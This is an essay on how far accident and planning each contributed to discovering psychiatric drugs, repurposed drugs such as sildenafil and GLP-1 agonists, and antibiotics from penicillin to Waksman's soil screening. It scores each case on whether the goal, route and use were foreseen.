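The antidepressant imipramine was first tried as a treatment for psychosis. The Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn had asked the company Geigy for an antipsychotic and received imipramine, which has the same side chain as chlorpromazine. In 1956 he found that it did not help psychosis and made some patients agitated, but three patients with depressive psychosis improved markedly within a few weeks. Kuhn gave the drug to 37 more depressed patients and presented all 40 cases to an audience of 12 at a congress in Zurich. He later acknowledged that chance had played a part but said it "was not decisive", because someone had to recognise what the drug was doing.

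Meprobamate, an early drug for anxiety, came out of Frank Berger's search for a chemical to protect penicillin from bacteria that destroy it. One candidate left laboratory animals limp and calm but awake, and meprobamate was designed as a longer-lasting version. Its success led Hoffmann-La Roche to seek a tranquilliser. The company's chemist Leo Sternbach tried a family of compounds he knew from earlier work on dyes, but the first ones did nothing. Another compound, chlordiazepoxide, sat untested until a laboratory clear-out in 1957. It was the first benzodiazepine.

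### Four patterns of accident and planning

Participants in these discoveries disagreed about how much was luck. Deniker credited the work on chlorpromazine to the idea that medicine could treat mental disorders, while Jean Thuillier, a member of the same team, said the discovery happened by chance. *The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) attributes such disputes mostly to different meanings of "serendipity". It defines the word as finding something unexpected or not sought, and assesses the first finding, usually made in the laboratory, separately from the later discovery of what the drug does for patients.

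| Pattern | First finding | Later finding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Accidental | Accidental | In 1963 Georges Carraz used valproic acid only to dissolve compounds he was testing against seizures, and every solution worked. Psychiatrists later noticed that it also stabilised mood |
| II | Accidental | Planned | Kuhn saw three depressed patients improve on imipramine, then tested it on more |
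| III | Planned | Accidental | Bayer sold phenobarbital as a sleeping drug. In 1912 Alfred Hauptmann gave it to epileptic patients whose seizures kept him awake, and they had fewer seizures even during the day |
| IV | Planned | Planned | Paul Janssen reasoned that a drug that counteracts amphetamine might treat psychosis, and his company made hundreds of compounds before finding haloperidol |

López-Muñoz and colleagues put lithium, chlorpromazine, iproniazid, imipramine and meprobamate in pattern II, and chlordiazepoxide in pattern IV. *Toward standardized usage of the word serendipity in the historiography of psychopharmacology*, an earlier study of 18 discoveries by Baumeister, Hawkins and López-Muñoz, also found that the most common pattern was an accidental observation followed by a planned demonstration.

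Some of the classifications are debatable. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues counted chlordiazepoxide as an accidental discovery, with good reason, because the sample had been forgotten. But Sternbach was looking for a tranquilliser and sent the compound for routine testing. Classifying the discovery as Pattern IV reflects his planned goal but leaves out the luck involved in reaching it.

In 1979 the psychiatrists Dilip Jeste, Christian Gillin and Richard Wyatt asked whether serendipity in biological psychiatry was a myth and, as quoted by López-Muñoz and colleagues, denied that the field's most important treatments came from it. They have a good case if "discovery" means showing that a drug works, because the researchers who did so had reasons for trying the drugs they did. Cade was testing a theory of mania, Kline was following up an animal experiment, and Delay and Deniker had Laborit's suggestion.

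But the trials do not explain where the idea of using these drugs came from. Doctors who gave patients iproniazid for tuberculosis were not trying to learn about depression, and Kuhn gave his patients imipramine because he expected it to treat a different illness. Jeste, Gillin and Wyatt are right that luck was not enough, but the accidental observations did happen.

Lithium is a partial exception, because doctors had tried it before Cade did. The American neurologist William Hammond gave lithium bromide to manic patients in 1871, and the Danish doctor Carl Lange used lithium for recurring depression in the 1880s. Lange chose it because he believed excess uric acid caused the illness, and lithium dissolves uric acid in a test tube. The theory was wrong and the treatment fell out of use. It is not known whether Cade had heard of this work.

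### Twenty newer antidepressants

In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025) applied the four patterns to 20 antidepressants developed after the founding drugs. They used original research papers, company documents and interviews with the people involved, and classified 18 as purely planned.

Fluoxetine, first sold as Prozac, is their model of planned discovery. In 1971 a team at Eli Lilly set out to find a drug that would block the reabsorption of serotonin, one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, without the heart and other side effects of imipramine and its relatives. The researchers knew that some antihistamines had a similar effect, so they started from those. They made 55 compounds and in 1972 identified fluoxetine as the most potent and selective. US regulators approved it in December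 1987.

One of the two exceptions is moclobemide, which a Swiss chemist made in 1972 while looking for drugs to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but tests in rats showed it blocked the same enzyme as iproniazid, and researchers then developed it as an antidepressant (pattern II).

The other is esketamine, one of the two mirror-image forms of the anaesthetic ketamine. López-Muñoz and colleagues put it in pattern III because, they say, people noticed the antidepressant effect in recreational users. This is doubtful, because they also date interest in the effect to the 1970s and recreational abuse to the mid-1990s. The first pilot study in depressed patients appeared in 2000. Ketamine's makers certainly did not intend it to treat depression, but the account of how people discovered this use needs better evidence.

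The figure of 18 out of 20 may also overstate the role of planning, mainly because the evidence comes largely from the discoverers. López-Muñoz and colleagues noted in 2012 that scientists tend to explain even unforeseen findings as the result of a well-planned hypothesis. The count also includes three planned drugs that are close versions of others on the list. Escitalopram and levomilnacipran are single mirror-image forms of older drugs, and the body makes desvenlafaxine from venlafaxine. Counting each pair once leaves 15 planned drugs out of 17, about the same share.

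### What the planned drugs inherited

Sixteen of the 18 planned drugs act mainly on the monoamines, a group of signalling chemicals that includes serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. Researchers learned to target this system largely by studying the two antidepressants discovered by accident. Iproniazid blocks an enzyme that breaks down monoamines, and imipramine stops nerve cells from reabsorbing them. Because both drugs raise monoamine activity and relieve depression, researchers in the 1960s proposed that depression involves a shortage of these chemicals. Chemists could then look for safer ways to produce the same effect. Researchers could have foreseen the route to fluoxetine in 1971, though it would have been very hard to foresee in 1950.

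Whether mirtazapine's discovery counts as accidental depends on where its history begins. López-Muñoz and colleagues say that serendipity played no part at any stage. But mirtazapine differs from the older antidepressant mianserin mainly by one nitrogen atom, and their 2022 paper puts mianserin in pattern II. A Dutch company made mianserin to treat asthma, migraine and allergies, but in 1969 researchers in Ireland noticed that it improved some people's mood and began calling it the "good mood pill".

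The 2022 classification has similar gaps. It puts all the later relatives of imipramine in pattern IV, on the grounds that companies developed them specifically as antidepressants. But according to the same paper, Merck investigated amitriptyline, the second drug in the family, as a treatment for psychosis. The psychiatrist Frank Ayd tried it for depression because imipramine had already worked. Tranylcypromine, also in pattern IV, came from a 1948 search for new amphetamines, and nobody found until 1959 that it blocked the same enzyme as iproniazid.

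Antipsychotics also built on earlier discoveries. By the mid-1970s, researchers had found that the strength of these drugs depended closely on how tightly they bound to the D2 dopamine receptor. *Monoaminergic and Histaminergic Strategies and Treatments in Brain Diseases* notes that this receptor remains an essential target for new drugs. Clozapine, the most effective drug for schizophrenia that resists other treatment, came from a Swiss company's attempts to modify imipramine.

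*The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* (2007) goes too far in arguing that every new class of psychiatric drug began with clinical innovation or a new observation. Janssen reached haloperidol from the observation that amphetamine abuse can resemble paranoid schizophrenia, although chlorpromazine was already known to treat psychosis. Agomelatine is a better counterexample. Its developers reasoned that depression often disturbs the body clock, so they looked for compounds that imitate the hormone melatonin. European regulators approved the drug as an antidepressant in 2009. Not all knowledge of monoamines came from accidents either. Arvid Carlsson's experiments with reserpine, a drug from a plant that Indian healers had long used as a tranquilliser, led him to discover that dopamine carries signals in the brain.

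A drug developed from an accidental one can still be planned, as amoxicillin was. But because the 18 planned drugs descend from accidental ones, they are weak evidence that planners could have succeeded without the accidents. They mostly show that once an unexpected drug works, chemists can improve on it by design.

Those improvements have been largely in safety and tolerability. López-Muñoz and colleagues report that about 30% of patients still do not respond to antidepressants, and suggest this may be partly because so many of the drugs act in similar ways. The American psychiatrist Donald Klein blamed the lack of new kinds of drug partly on a loss of serendipity. In PsychiatryOnline's *'Serendipity' Endangered in Psychiatric Research* (2008), he complained that people who quote Pasteur on chance and the prepared mind put too much emphasis on the preparation. López-Muñoz and colleagues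 add that researchers now spend less time watching patients, and that placebo-controlled trials have become the main way to show that a drug works. A loss of serendipity is a plausible explanation, but psychiatry may also have slowed down because the easy discoveries had already been made, and nobody can count the side effects that doctors would have noticed if they had been less hurried.

### Xanomeline, a recent accident

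The first schizophrenia drug to reach the US market without acting directly on dopamine receptors also started with a side effect. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped that xanomeline would treat Alzheimer's disease by stimulating muscarinic receptors, which respond to the signalling chemical acetylcholine. Lyman and McCutcheon recount that during the trials, patients with hallucinations and delusions began to have fewer of them. But xanomeline caused serious stomach and bowel problems, which held back its development.

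About two decades later, researchers solved this by design, combining xanomeline with trospium, which blocks muscarinic receptors but does not pass from the blood into the brain. Trospium therefore counteracts xanomeline in the gut and leaves its effect on the brain intact. The combination reduced psychotic symptoms in three placebo-controlled trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2024.

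Planned attempts to move beyond dopamine have had mixed results. Emraclidine acts on only one of the two muscarinic receptors that xanomeline stimulates and failed in trials, possibly because the other receptor matters too. Iclepertin, which came from a theory about the signalling chemical glutamate, improved patients' thinking in mid-stage trials but failed in the final ones. Evenamide, which also affects glutamate signalling, has shown some benefit when added to other drugs. Three drugs are too few to prove that accidents work better than design, but they do show that accidents remained useful after the 1950s.

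### Scoring the psychiatric drugs

| Drug | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Partly | No | No | No |
| Chlorpromazine | No | No | Partly | No |
| Iproniazid | No | No | No | No |
| Imipramine | No | No | No | No |
| Meprobamate | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Chlordiazepoxide | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fluoxetine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
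| Xanomeline for psychosis | No | No | Probably not | No |

Lithium's goal is rated "partly" because Cade was studying mania, but he was looking for its cause rather than a treatment, and he first used lithium only to dissolve uric acid. Meprobamate's makers wanted a calming drug, but only because of what Berger had already seen in his animals.

The third question is the hardest to answer. For chlorpromazine, the answer is "partly", because Laborit proposed a psychiatric use before Delay and Deniker tested it, but only after seeing its effect on surgical patients. The answer is fairly clear for iproniazid and imipramine. Many psychiatrists in the early 1950s agreed with Freud that depression had purely psychological causes, so they would have doubted that any drug could treat it.

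Lithium met resistance even after Cade published his results. In 1960, a leading pharmacology textbook, Goodman and Gilman's *The Pharmacological Basis of Therapeutics*, still stated that the lithium ion had "no therapeutic applications". US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970.

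## Drugs whose main use was found through unexpected effects

Drugs in other fields have also changed purpose during development, as iproniazid and xanomeline did in psychiatry. The best-known is sildenafil (Viagra), which Pfizer intended for heart disease but sold for erectile dysfunction.

### Sildenafil

Two people who worked on Viagra have described how its main use was found. *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research* (Pritchard, 2001) includes a workshop talk by Gill Samuels of Pfizer. Ian Osterloh, who led the later clinical trials, gave his account in *How I discovered Viagra*, published in Cosmos.

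The programme began in 1985 as a search for a drug to lower blood pressure. Pfizer's researchers wanted to strengthen the effect of a hormone that relaxes blood vessels through a messenger molecule called cyclic GMP. Blocking PDE5, the enzyme that breaks down cyclic GMP, would make the messenger last longer. Around the same time, other scientists showed that blood vessels relax themselves with nitric oxide, which also acts through cyclic GMP. Pfizer then turned to angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Doctors already treated angina with nitrates, which supply nitric oxide. But *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors* explains that nitrates soon lose their effect with continuous use, and researchers hoped to avoid this by acting on cyclic GMP instead.

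Clinical trials of sildenafil for angina began in 1991, but the drug had only a weak effect. In a ten-day study, healthy volunteers taking high doses three times a day reported headaches, indigestion and muscle aches. Some also reported erections several days after the first dose. Osterloh remembers that nobody at Pfizer thought much of this, and that he wondered who would take a pill on a Wednesday to get an erection on a Saturday. The team kept studying the drug for angina until it found that sildenafil amplified the effect of nitrates, which could make blood pressure fall too low. By then, men in more of the volunteer studies were reporting erections.

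Scientists outside Pfizer had meanwhile worked out most of the biology. In 1983 the British researcher Giles Brindley injected his own penis with a drug just before a lecture to American urologists, to show that a drug could produce an erection. *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors* credits three groups with identifying nitric oxide as the molecule responsible for erections, in 1991 and 1992. One group, which included Jacob Rajfer and Louis Ignarro, tested strips of erectile tissue from 21 men who were having penile implants. Electrical stimulation relaxed the strips, and chemicals that block nitric oxide production prevented this. The tissue relaxed more when the researchers added a substance that blocks the breakdown of cyclic GMP. *Nitric oxide* (July 1992) reported that small doses of drugs that block nitric oxide production abolished erections in rats.

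By mid-1992, an expert could have proposed a PDE5 blocker for erectile dysfunction without hearing about the volunteers. But Samuels says very few people believed a pill could help, and some clinicians doubted that an oral drug could selectively open the blood vessels of the penis, although the volunteers had already shown that it could.

Samuels and Osterloh differ slightly on how quickly Pfizer understood the reports. Samuels says new research on nitric oxide made them interesting, while Osterloh says the team dismissed them at first. Ignarro, in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, also recalls that Pfizer did not know what to make of them. Osterloh's version is more convincing because it does not flatter his own team.

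Pfizer shifted its work on sildenafil to erectile dysfunction in 1992 and began a small pilot study in late 1993. Men with erectile dysfunction from psychological causes took sildenafil and a placebo at different times and watched erotic videos while a device measured their erections. A second study showed that a single dose worked, so men would not have to start taking the drug days in advance. In a later trial of more than 300 men, about 90% responded at the highest dose. Pfizer had to develop its own questionnaire because there was no accepted way to measure the result at home. It tested the drug in 4,000 to 5,000 people before US regulators approved it in March 1998.

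### Minoxidil and thalidomide

Minoxidil's unexpected effect, hair growth, was easier to see, but the company was slower to act on it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How minoxidil was transformed from an antihypertensive to hair-loss drug* traces the drug to 1960, when chemists at the American company Upjohn were studying stomach acid. A compound they had ordered from a catalogue failed for that purpose but lowered blood pressure in dogs. They made hundreds of variations of it, including minoxidil, so even the drug's first use, treating high blood pressure, came from a surprise.

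Between 60% and 80% of patients who took minoxidil for high blood pressure grew extra hair. Upjohn, the drug's maker, did not want to be associated with baldness cures, and dermatologists doubted that the drug could revive the shrunken follicles on a bald scalp. According to an obituary in the Miami Herald, two researchers named Kahn and Grant had a minoxidil solution to apply to the scalp ready in late 1971, but Upjohn did not begin trials of such a solution until 1978. In one large trial, about a third of users had worthwhile regrowth after a year.

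The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide as a sedative in the 1950s, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Repurposing medicinal compounds for blood cancer treatment* estimates that 10,000 or more children were born with malformations, and the drug left the market in 1961. *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* recounts that a doctor named Sheskin then gave it to leprosy patients as a sedative and saw their painful skin lesions clear up. He reported this in 1965.

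Reasoning played a larger part in thalidomide's use against cancer. In 1994 Robert D'Amato, working in Judah Folkman's laboratory, showed that the drug stops new blood vessels from growing. Tumours need new vessels, so this was a reason to test it against cancer, and by 1999 doctors had shown that it worked in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* dates the US approvals to 1998 for a complication of leprosy and 2006 for myeloma. Scientists later found an important part of how the drug works that the original reasoning had missed. Thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon, which leads to the loss of two other proteins that myeloma cells depend on.

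### Was the effect of GLP-1 drugs on obesity an accident?

GLP-1 is a gut hormone that helps the body release insulin after a meal. Drugs that imitate it include semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. The dates contradict most of the common claim, made by Yao in *Modern drug development is missing serendipity*, that these drugs were designed for diabetes and that researchers discovered their effect on obesity "by accident after clinical trials".

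The use of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes was foreseen. In 1932 the Belgian scientist Jean La Barre suggested that a gut hormone might one day treat the disease. Svetlana Mojsov and Joel Habener identified the active form of GLP-1 in 1986 (Friedman, 2024, *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs*). The hormone lasts only one or two minutes in the blood, so a useful drug would have to last much longer.

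One solution came from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. John Eng was screening the venom for small proteins that begin with the amino acid histidine, as GLP-1 and several other gut hormones do. He found exendin-4, which acts on the same receptor as GLP-1 and has a half-life of 2.4 hours. A synthetic version, exenatide, reached the market for diabetes in 2005, according to *GLP-1 based therapy of obesity and type 2 diabetes*. Few experts would have looked for a diabetes drug in lizard venom. But patients lost only 1.6 kg on exenatide, and semaglutide is a modified form of human GLP-1, not of exendin-4.

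The evidence on appetite is older than any of these products. Researchers had noticed that animals almost stopped eating after receiving transplants of certain tumours that produce glucagon, a hormone made from the same precursor as GLP-1. In January 1996 a British group reported that rats ate much less after injections of GLP-1 into the brain. Other rodent studies suggested that injections elsewhere in the body had no such effect.

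The Danish nutrition researcher Arne Astrup was already testing the idea in people. Astrup (2024), in *Reflections on the discovery GLP-1 as a satiety hormone*, describes a study in 1995 and 1996 in which 20 healthy young men received an infusion of GLP-1 on one day and salt water on another. They had the same breakfast both days, then ate as much lunch as they wanted. With GLP-1 they ate 12% less. A later study of only six people found no effect, but when researchers pooled data from 147 participants in six studies, the average reduction was 13%.

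Novo Nordisk, the company that later made semaglutide, filed a patent on this use on 12 November 1996, with obesity named in the title. Lotte Knudsen, who led the company's work on GLP-1, was one of the inventors. Friedman writes that she expected it to become an obesity treatment from the outset. People tend to overstate their foresight after a success, and his article celebrates a prize she had won, but the patent was filed before the success. Companies often list speculative uses in patents, though a human experiment supported this one.

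The obesity trials were also deliberate. Knudsen started them with a high dose of liraglutide, an earlier Novo Nordisk drug, despite resistance inside the company. Astrup led a 20-week trial that was used to choose the daily dose of 3 mg. About 4,000 people took part in the final stage of testing and lost about 5 kg on average.

The amount of weight people lost on semaglutide was a surprise. Its designers wanted a drug that patients could inject once a week instead of every day. In diabetes trials, 40% of patients on a 2 mg dose lost more than a tenth of their weight. In obesity trials, the average loss was 12.4% of body weight compared with placebo. The finding that people ate 12% less at lunch gave little reason to expect this, so Yao is right that nobody could have predicted the size of the effect before human trials. But by 1996 the researchers had named the goal, the route and the direction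 of the effect.

Some of the later benefits follow from losing weight. For example, US regulators approved semaglutide in August 2025 for a liver disease that often accompanies obesity. The prediction that semaglutide would slow early Alzheimer's disease failed in two large trials, which Novo Nordisk reported in November 2025. The most surprising possibility is a treatment for addiction. Astrup notes that the drugs may reduce the desire for alcohol, tobacco and even opioids. *Incretin-Based Therapies* reviews the idea and points out that many tissues outside the pancreas have GLP-1 receptors. Nobody designed the drugs for this, but appetite and addiction both involve the brain's response to rewards, so the idea would not have seemed absurd beforehand.

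### Counting the new uses

DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel (2006) studied who discovers new uses for drugs. They took the 29 drugs with new active molecules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1998 and searched medical literature and patents from the next five years for new uses. They found 143, or about five per drug. They then traced the first report of each use and asked its authors whether the idea was theirs.

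Clinicians made 82 of the 143 discoveries (57%) in their own practice, independently of research at a drug company or university. The researchers call these "field" discoveries. The other 61 were "central" discoveries, in which company or university researchers took part.

The study shows that much of the search for new uses takes place outside research organisations, but not how much of it depends on luck. A doctor who knows how a drug works may have good reasons to try it on a related disease, and a company laboratory can discover something by accident. The 143 uses were also first reports, many of which had not been through a proper trial.

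Other researchers have measured how much new uses matter commercially. Annetine Gelijns, Nathan Rosenberg and Alan Moskowitz (1998) looked at the 20 best-selling US drugs of 1993 and found that by 1995, 40% of their revenue came from secondary uses. Pritchard and two colleagues then asked the makers of the 50 leading branded products in Britain's National Health Service when each use had received approval. They got answers for 40 and compared them with prescribing records:

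| Reason for the prescription | Share by value |
|---|---|
| Original use | 62% |
| New approved use | 15% |
| Unlicensed use | 6% |
| Unknown | 17% |

Excluding unknown cases, follow-on uses made up 21/83, or 25%. The share varied widely among products. The researchers found no follow-on prescribing for 19 of the 40 products, while for three it exceeded 70%. The British figure for the eight drugs that were also in the American sample was 56%, so much of the gap between the two studies comes from the choice of drugs.

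Both studies count later uses, whether or not anyone was surprised by them. For example, ACE inhibitors, which companies designed to lower blood pressure, later became a standard treatment for heart failure. In the 1970s cardiologists thought a good heart failure drug should widen blood vessels, and they knew ACE inhibitors did this, so they were an obvious treatment to try.

Beta-blockers met much more resistance as a treatment for heart failure. They dampen the nerve signals that stimulate the heart, and most cardiologists thought a failing heart needed those signals. When a Swedish group reported in 1975 that beta-blockers helped, British doctors were sceptical, partly because the study had no control group. In a 1980s trial, a related drug given at full dose increased deaths. But doctors learned to adjust the dose to each patient, and in a later trial 145 of 1,990 patients on the beta-blocker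 metoprolol died, compared with 217 of 2,001 on placebo. This is the strong form of an unanticipated solution, because experts who considered it in advance thought it would do harm.

### Turning luck into a method

Drug companies and doctors now deliberately look for new uses for drugs, which they call repurposing. While Monsanto was developing the arthritis drug celecoxib, its researchers searched population studies for other effects of similar painkillers. This led them to test it against familial polyposis, an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. This use came from a planned search, although Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues counted celecoxib among the accidental cancer drugs.

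Databases extend the same approach to thousands of drugs. *Repurposing drugs in oncology (ReDO)*, for instance, collects the evidence that sildenafil and related drugs might work against cancer. Machine-learning programs can use patterns in known pairs of drugs and diseases to rank untested pairs. Docking, another computer method, estimates how well each drug in a library would fit a chosen protein.

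*A Free Web-Based Protocol to Assist Structure-Based Virtual Screening Experiments* tested docking on cases with known answers. The program ranked thalidomide 196th when it matched a drug library against the protein cereblon. A laboratory working down the list would have had to test 195 other drugs first, which is feasible, but the ranking was not a precise prediction. The test also started with the right protein, and scientists had learned that cereblon matters in myeloma by studying thalidomide.

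However researchers choose candidate drugs, they still have to test them in patients. A trial platform makes testing cheaper by comparing several drugs within one continuing study. As in a chemical screen, researchers don't have to predict which drug will work, as long as they include it among those tested. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, tested existing drugs in people in hospital with COVID-19. It found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, while the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine did not help.

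### Uses that nobody pays to test

The historical record includes only the uses that someone had a reason to pursue. In *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2026), Budish, Durvasula and colleagues studied new drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014. Ten years before a drug was due to lose its protection from cheap generic copies, it had about a 7% chance of gaining approval for a new use that year. That chance then fell every year and was close to zero after the protection ended.

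Once generic copies of a drug are on sale, a company can still patent a new use, but it can't enforce the patent because doctors will prescribe the generic version. For example, generic copies of the diabetes drug metformin arrived in 2002, and cancer specialists later found hints that it might treat or prevent cancer. No company would pay for a large trial, and it is still not known whether metformin works against cancer.

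Budish and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that researchers run out of good ideas as a drug gets older. First, drugs with longer protection gained more new uses, even when the extra years came from the length of the original trials. Second, after a drug's protection ended, companies kept developing combination pills that included it, and these pills can be protected from copying. Budish and colleagues estimate that enforceable patents would have produced another 0.1 to 0.4 uses per drug, or 200 to 800 more uses across about 2,000 drugs.

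A similar problem affects uses that doctors discover. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong argue in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that clinicians often have little incentive to publicise a new use beyond their own patients. Some of the 19 British products with no follow-on prescribing may therefore have had other uses that nobody tested or publicised. Not all the missing uses would have been surprises. The case for metformin, for example, rests on evidence that specialists already have. There are probably more useful side effects than the record suggests, but we can't tell from this whether the share of surprises would be higher too.

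### Scoring the drugs with new uses

In this table, the goal is that of the research that found the use, and the last column refers to the drug's original makers.

| Drug and use | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sildenafil for erectile dysfunction | No | No | Partly | No |
| Minoxidil for hair loss | No | No | No | No |
| Thalidomide for the leprosy complication | No | No | No | No |
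| Thalidomide for myeloma | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Beta-blockers for heart failure | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLP-1 drugs for diabetes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GLP-1 drugs for obesity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Sildenafil is rated "partly" on the third question because the answer changed so quickly. In 1985 almost no one would have expected it to work, but by late 1992 published experiments suggested it might. In 1996 specialists could have predicted that the GLP-1 drugs would cause some weight loss, but probably not enough to make semaglutide one of the most important drugs of its time. The route counts as foreseen only from the 1990s, when the experiments on appetite began.

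## Antibiotics: Fleming's mould and the systematic search of soil

Penicillin is probably the most famous accidental discovery in medicine, but most later antibiotics came from planned searches. The American microbiologist Selman Waksman introduced the term "antibiotic" for a small molecule, made by one microbe, that stops other microbes from growing. People now also use it for synthetic drugs that kill bacteria.

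### The mould and the legend

In the summer of 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was studying colonies of staphylococci, which often infect wounds. He left some culture plates on his bench when he went on holiday. When he came back in September, a mould was growing on one of them, and the bacteria near it had dissolved. Fleming grew more of the mould and named its product penicillin. According to *Antibiotic Discovery* (Ribeiro da Cunha, Fonseca and Calado, 2019), penicillin was the first substance known to harm bacteria more than white blood cells. Fleming had reason to care about this because he had seen in the First World War that antiseptics in deep wounds killed the white cells that fight infection.

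John Burdon Sanderson and John Tyndall both described moulds holding back bacteria in the 1870s, decades before Fleming. In 1897 a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, reported that a *Penicillium* mould could protect guinea pigs from dangerous bacteria. None of these reports led to a drug. As with the limp-eared rabbits, only one of the people who saw nearly the same thing became famous for it, in this case Fleming.

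Ronald Hare, who worked at St Mary's at the time, argued in *The Birth of Penicillin* (1970) that the spore more likely came from the laboratory below, where a colleague was growing moulds, than through an open window, as the popular story has it. He thought the window was usually shut.

Hare also tried to repeat the discovery and found it surprisingly difficult. Penicillin attacks bacteria while they are growing and has little visible effect on a mature colony, so the mould must have started growing first. But staphylococci grow fastest at body temperature, while the mould grows best at about 20°C. Hare concluded that Fleming had not put the plate in an incubator, and that cool weather had let the mould grow before warmer days let the bacteria grow. His explanation is plausible and fits London's weather records, which show a cool spell from 28 July to 6 August followed by a warmer period,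 but nobody observed the plate during that time.

Fleming did little to develop penicillin. He and his assistants could make only small, unstable amounts. In his 1929 paper he suggested using it as an antiseptic, but the paper's title mentions only a laboratory use, suppressing unwanted bacteria to make another species easier to isolate. He injected it into healthy animals to check that it was safe, but did not try it on infected ones.

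That experiment took place in Oxford more than a decade later. Ernst Chain had searched the literature for antibacterial substances made by microbes and found Fleming's paper. He and Howard Florey began a systematic study of penicillin in 1939, and their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract it. In May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. Large-scale production followed in North America during the war.

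Florey later said that scientific interest had motivated the team more than the hope of curing people, but their work was still a planned test of a known substance. Penicillin therefore fits the most common pattern among the psychiatric drugs, an accidental observation followed by a planned demonstration.

### Planned searches among dyes

Planned searches had already given doctors two kinds of antibacterial drug. Paul Ehrlich's team found Salvarsan by modifying atoxyl, an arsenic compound dating from 1859, and testing the results. In the 1920s the German company Bayer applied the same method to azo dyes, some of which were known to act against bacteria. In 1932 its researcher Gerhard Domagk found that a red dye, Prontosil, cured mice infected with streptococci. He later used it on two children who were close to death, including his daughter.

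Bayer's plan worked, but the reasoning behind it was partly wrong. When Prontosil went on sale in 1935, other researchers were discovering that the dye part of the molecule did nothing. The body breaks Prontosil down and releases sulfanilamide, a colourless chemical that the dye industry had used for years and nobody could patent. Prontosil has almost no effect on bacteria in a test tube, so Domagk discovered its effect only because he tested it in living animals.

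Once chemists knew which part of the drug was active, they could design better versions. By the end of the Second World War, companies had made more than 5,000 related compounds, known as the sulfa drugs (Leisner, 2020, *The Diverse Search for Synthetic, Semisynthetic and Natural Product Antibiotics*).

### Waksman's search of the soil

Waksman noticed in 1937 that actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, stopped other bacteria from growing. He reasoned that microbes competing for space and food had evolved chemical weapons, and that some of these might make good drugs. From 1939 his laboratory at Rutgers University in New Jersey searched for them systematically. Terekhov, Osterman and Smirnov (2018), in *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery*, describe the core of the method, which is now known as the Waksman platform. The whole process went roughly as follows:

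1. Spread soil bacteria on a plate of agar, a nutrient jelly, so that they grow into separate colonies.
2. Cover them with a second layer of agar that contains a test microbe.
3. Look for clear zones, where something from a colony has stopped the test microbe from growing.
4. Grow the promising colonies in liquid, and dilute the liquid repeatedly to find the lowest concentration that still works.
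5. Purify the active substance and check whether it is already known.
6. Test it in animals, first for toxicity and then against infections.

Waksman's group screened well over 10,000 strains. Its first finds, including actinomycin and streptothricin, were too toxic to give to patients. In 1943 Albert Schatz, a graduate student in the laboratory, found streptomycin in two strains of *Streptomyces griseus*, one from farm soil and the other from a chicken's throat. Merck began selling it in 1946 for tuberculosis, which penicillin does not cure. Streptomycin was safe enough to use, although doctors later worried that it could damage hearing.

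Waksman had started before the Oxford team tested penicillin on infected mice, so the idea of searching soil did not depend on penicillin's success. But that success gave drug companies a strong reason to invest in similar searches. Leisner lists 21 antibacterial drugs and drug classes discovered between 1943 and 1960. Fourteen were natural products, six were synthetic, and one had both natural and synthetic origins. The best-known natural classes include:

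| Discovered | Class | Example | What it blocks in bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Aminoglycosides | Streptomycin | Making proteins |
| 1945 | Cephalosporins | Cephalosporin C | Building the cell wall |
| 1945 | Amphenicols | Chloramphenicol | Making proteins |
| 1945 | Tetracyclines | Chlortetracycline | Making proteins |
| About 1950 | Macrolides | Erythromycin | Making proteins |
| 1953 | Glycopeptides | Vancomycin | Building the cell wall |
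| 1957 | Ansamycins | Rifamycin | Copying DNA into RNA |

These dates mostly follow Leisner; Ribeiro da Cunha and colleagues place several of the discoveries a few years later.

In 1939 Waksman expected that a soil microbe would turn out to make a chemical that killed harmful bacteria without poisoning the patient, but nobody could predict which microbe or which chemical. The mould that makes cephalosporins came from the sea near a sewage outlet in Sardinia, and the bacterium that makes vancomycin came from soil that a missionary had sent from Borneo. Chemists usually worked out a compound's structure, and how it killed bacteria, only after they knew that it worked. Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, notes that researchers found almost all antibiotic classes by testing rather than by design.

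Leisner contrasts the search of soil with work on synthetic compounds. Between 1943 and 1953, chemists at the Danish company LEO Pharma could estimate how many compounds of a given type they needed to make to be fairly sure they had not missed an active one, but nobody could make such an estimate for soil.

### Why the run ended

By 1950 the searches were already turning up mostly known antibiotics. Leisner quotes one research team as writing that after screening several hundred thousand soil microbes, a laboratory would be unusually lucky if one or two were still of interest. Terekhov and colleagues cite a later estimate that each new antibiotic would require screening more than 10 million. These figures come from different sources and are not strictly comparable with Waksman's 10,000 strains, but there is a clear trend towards more screening for each new antibiotic.

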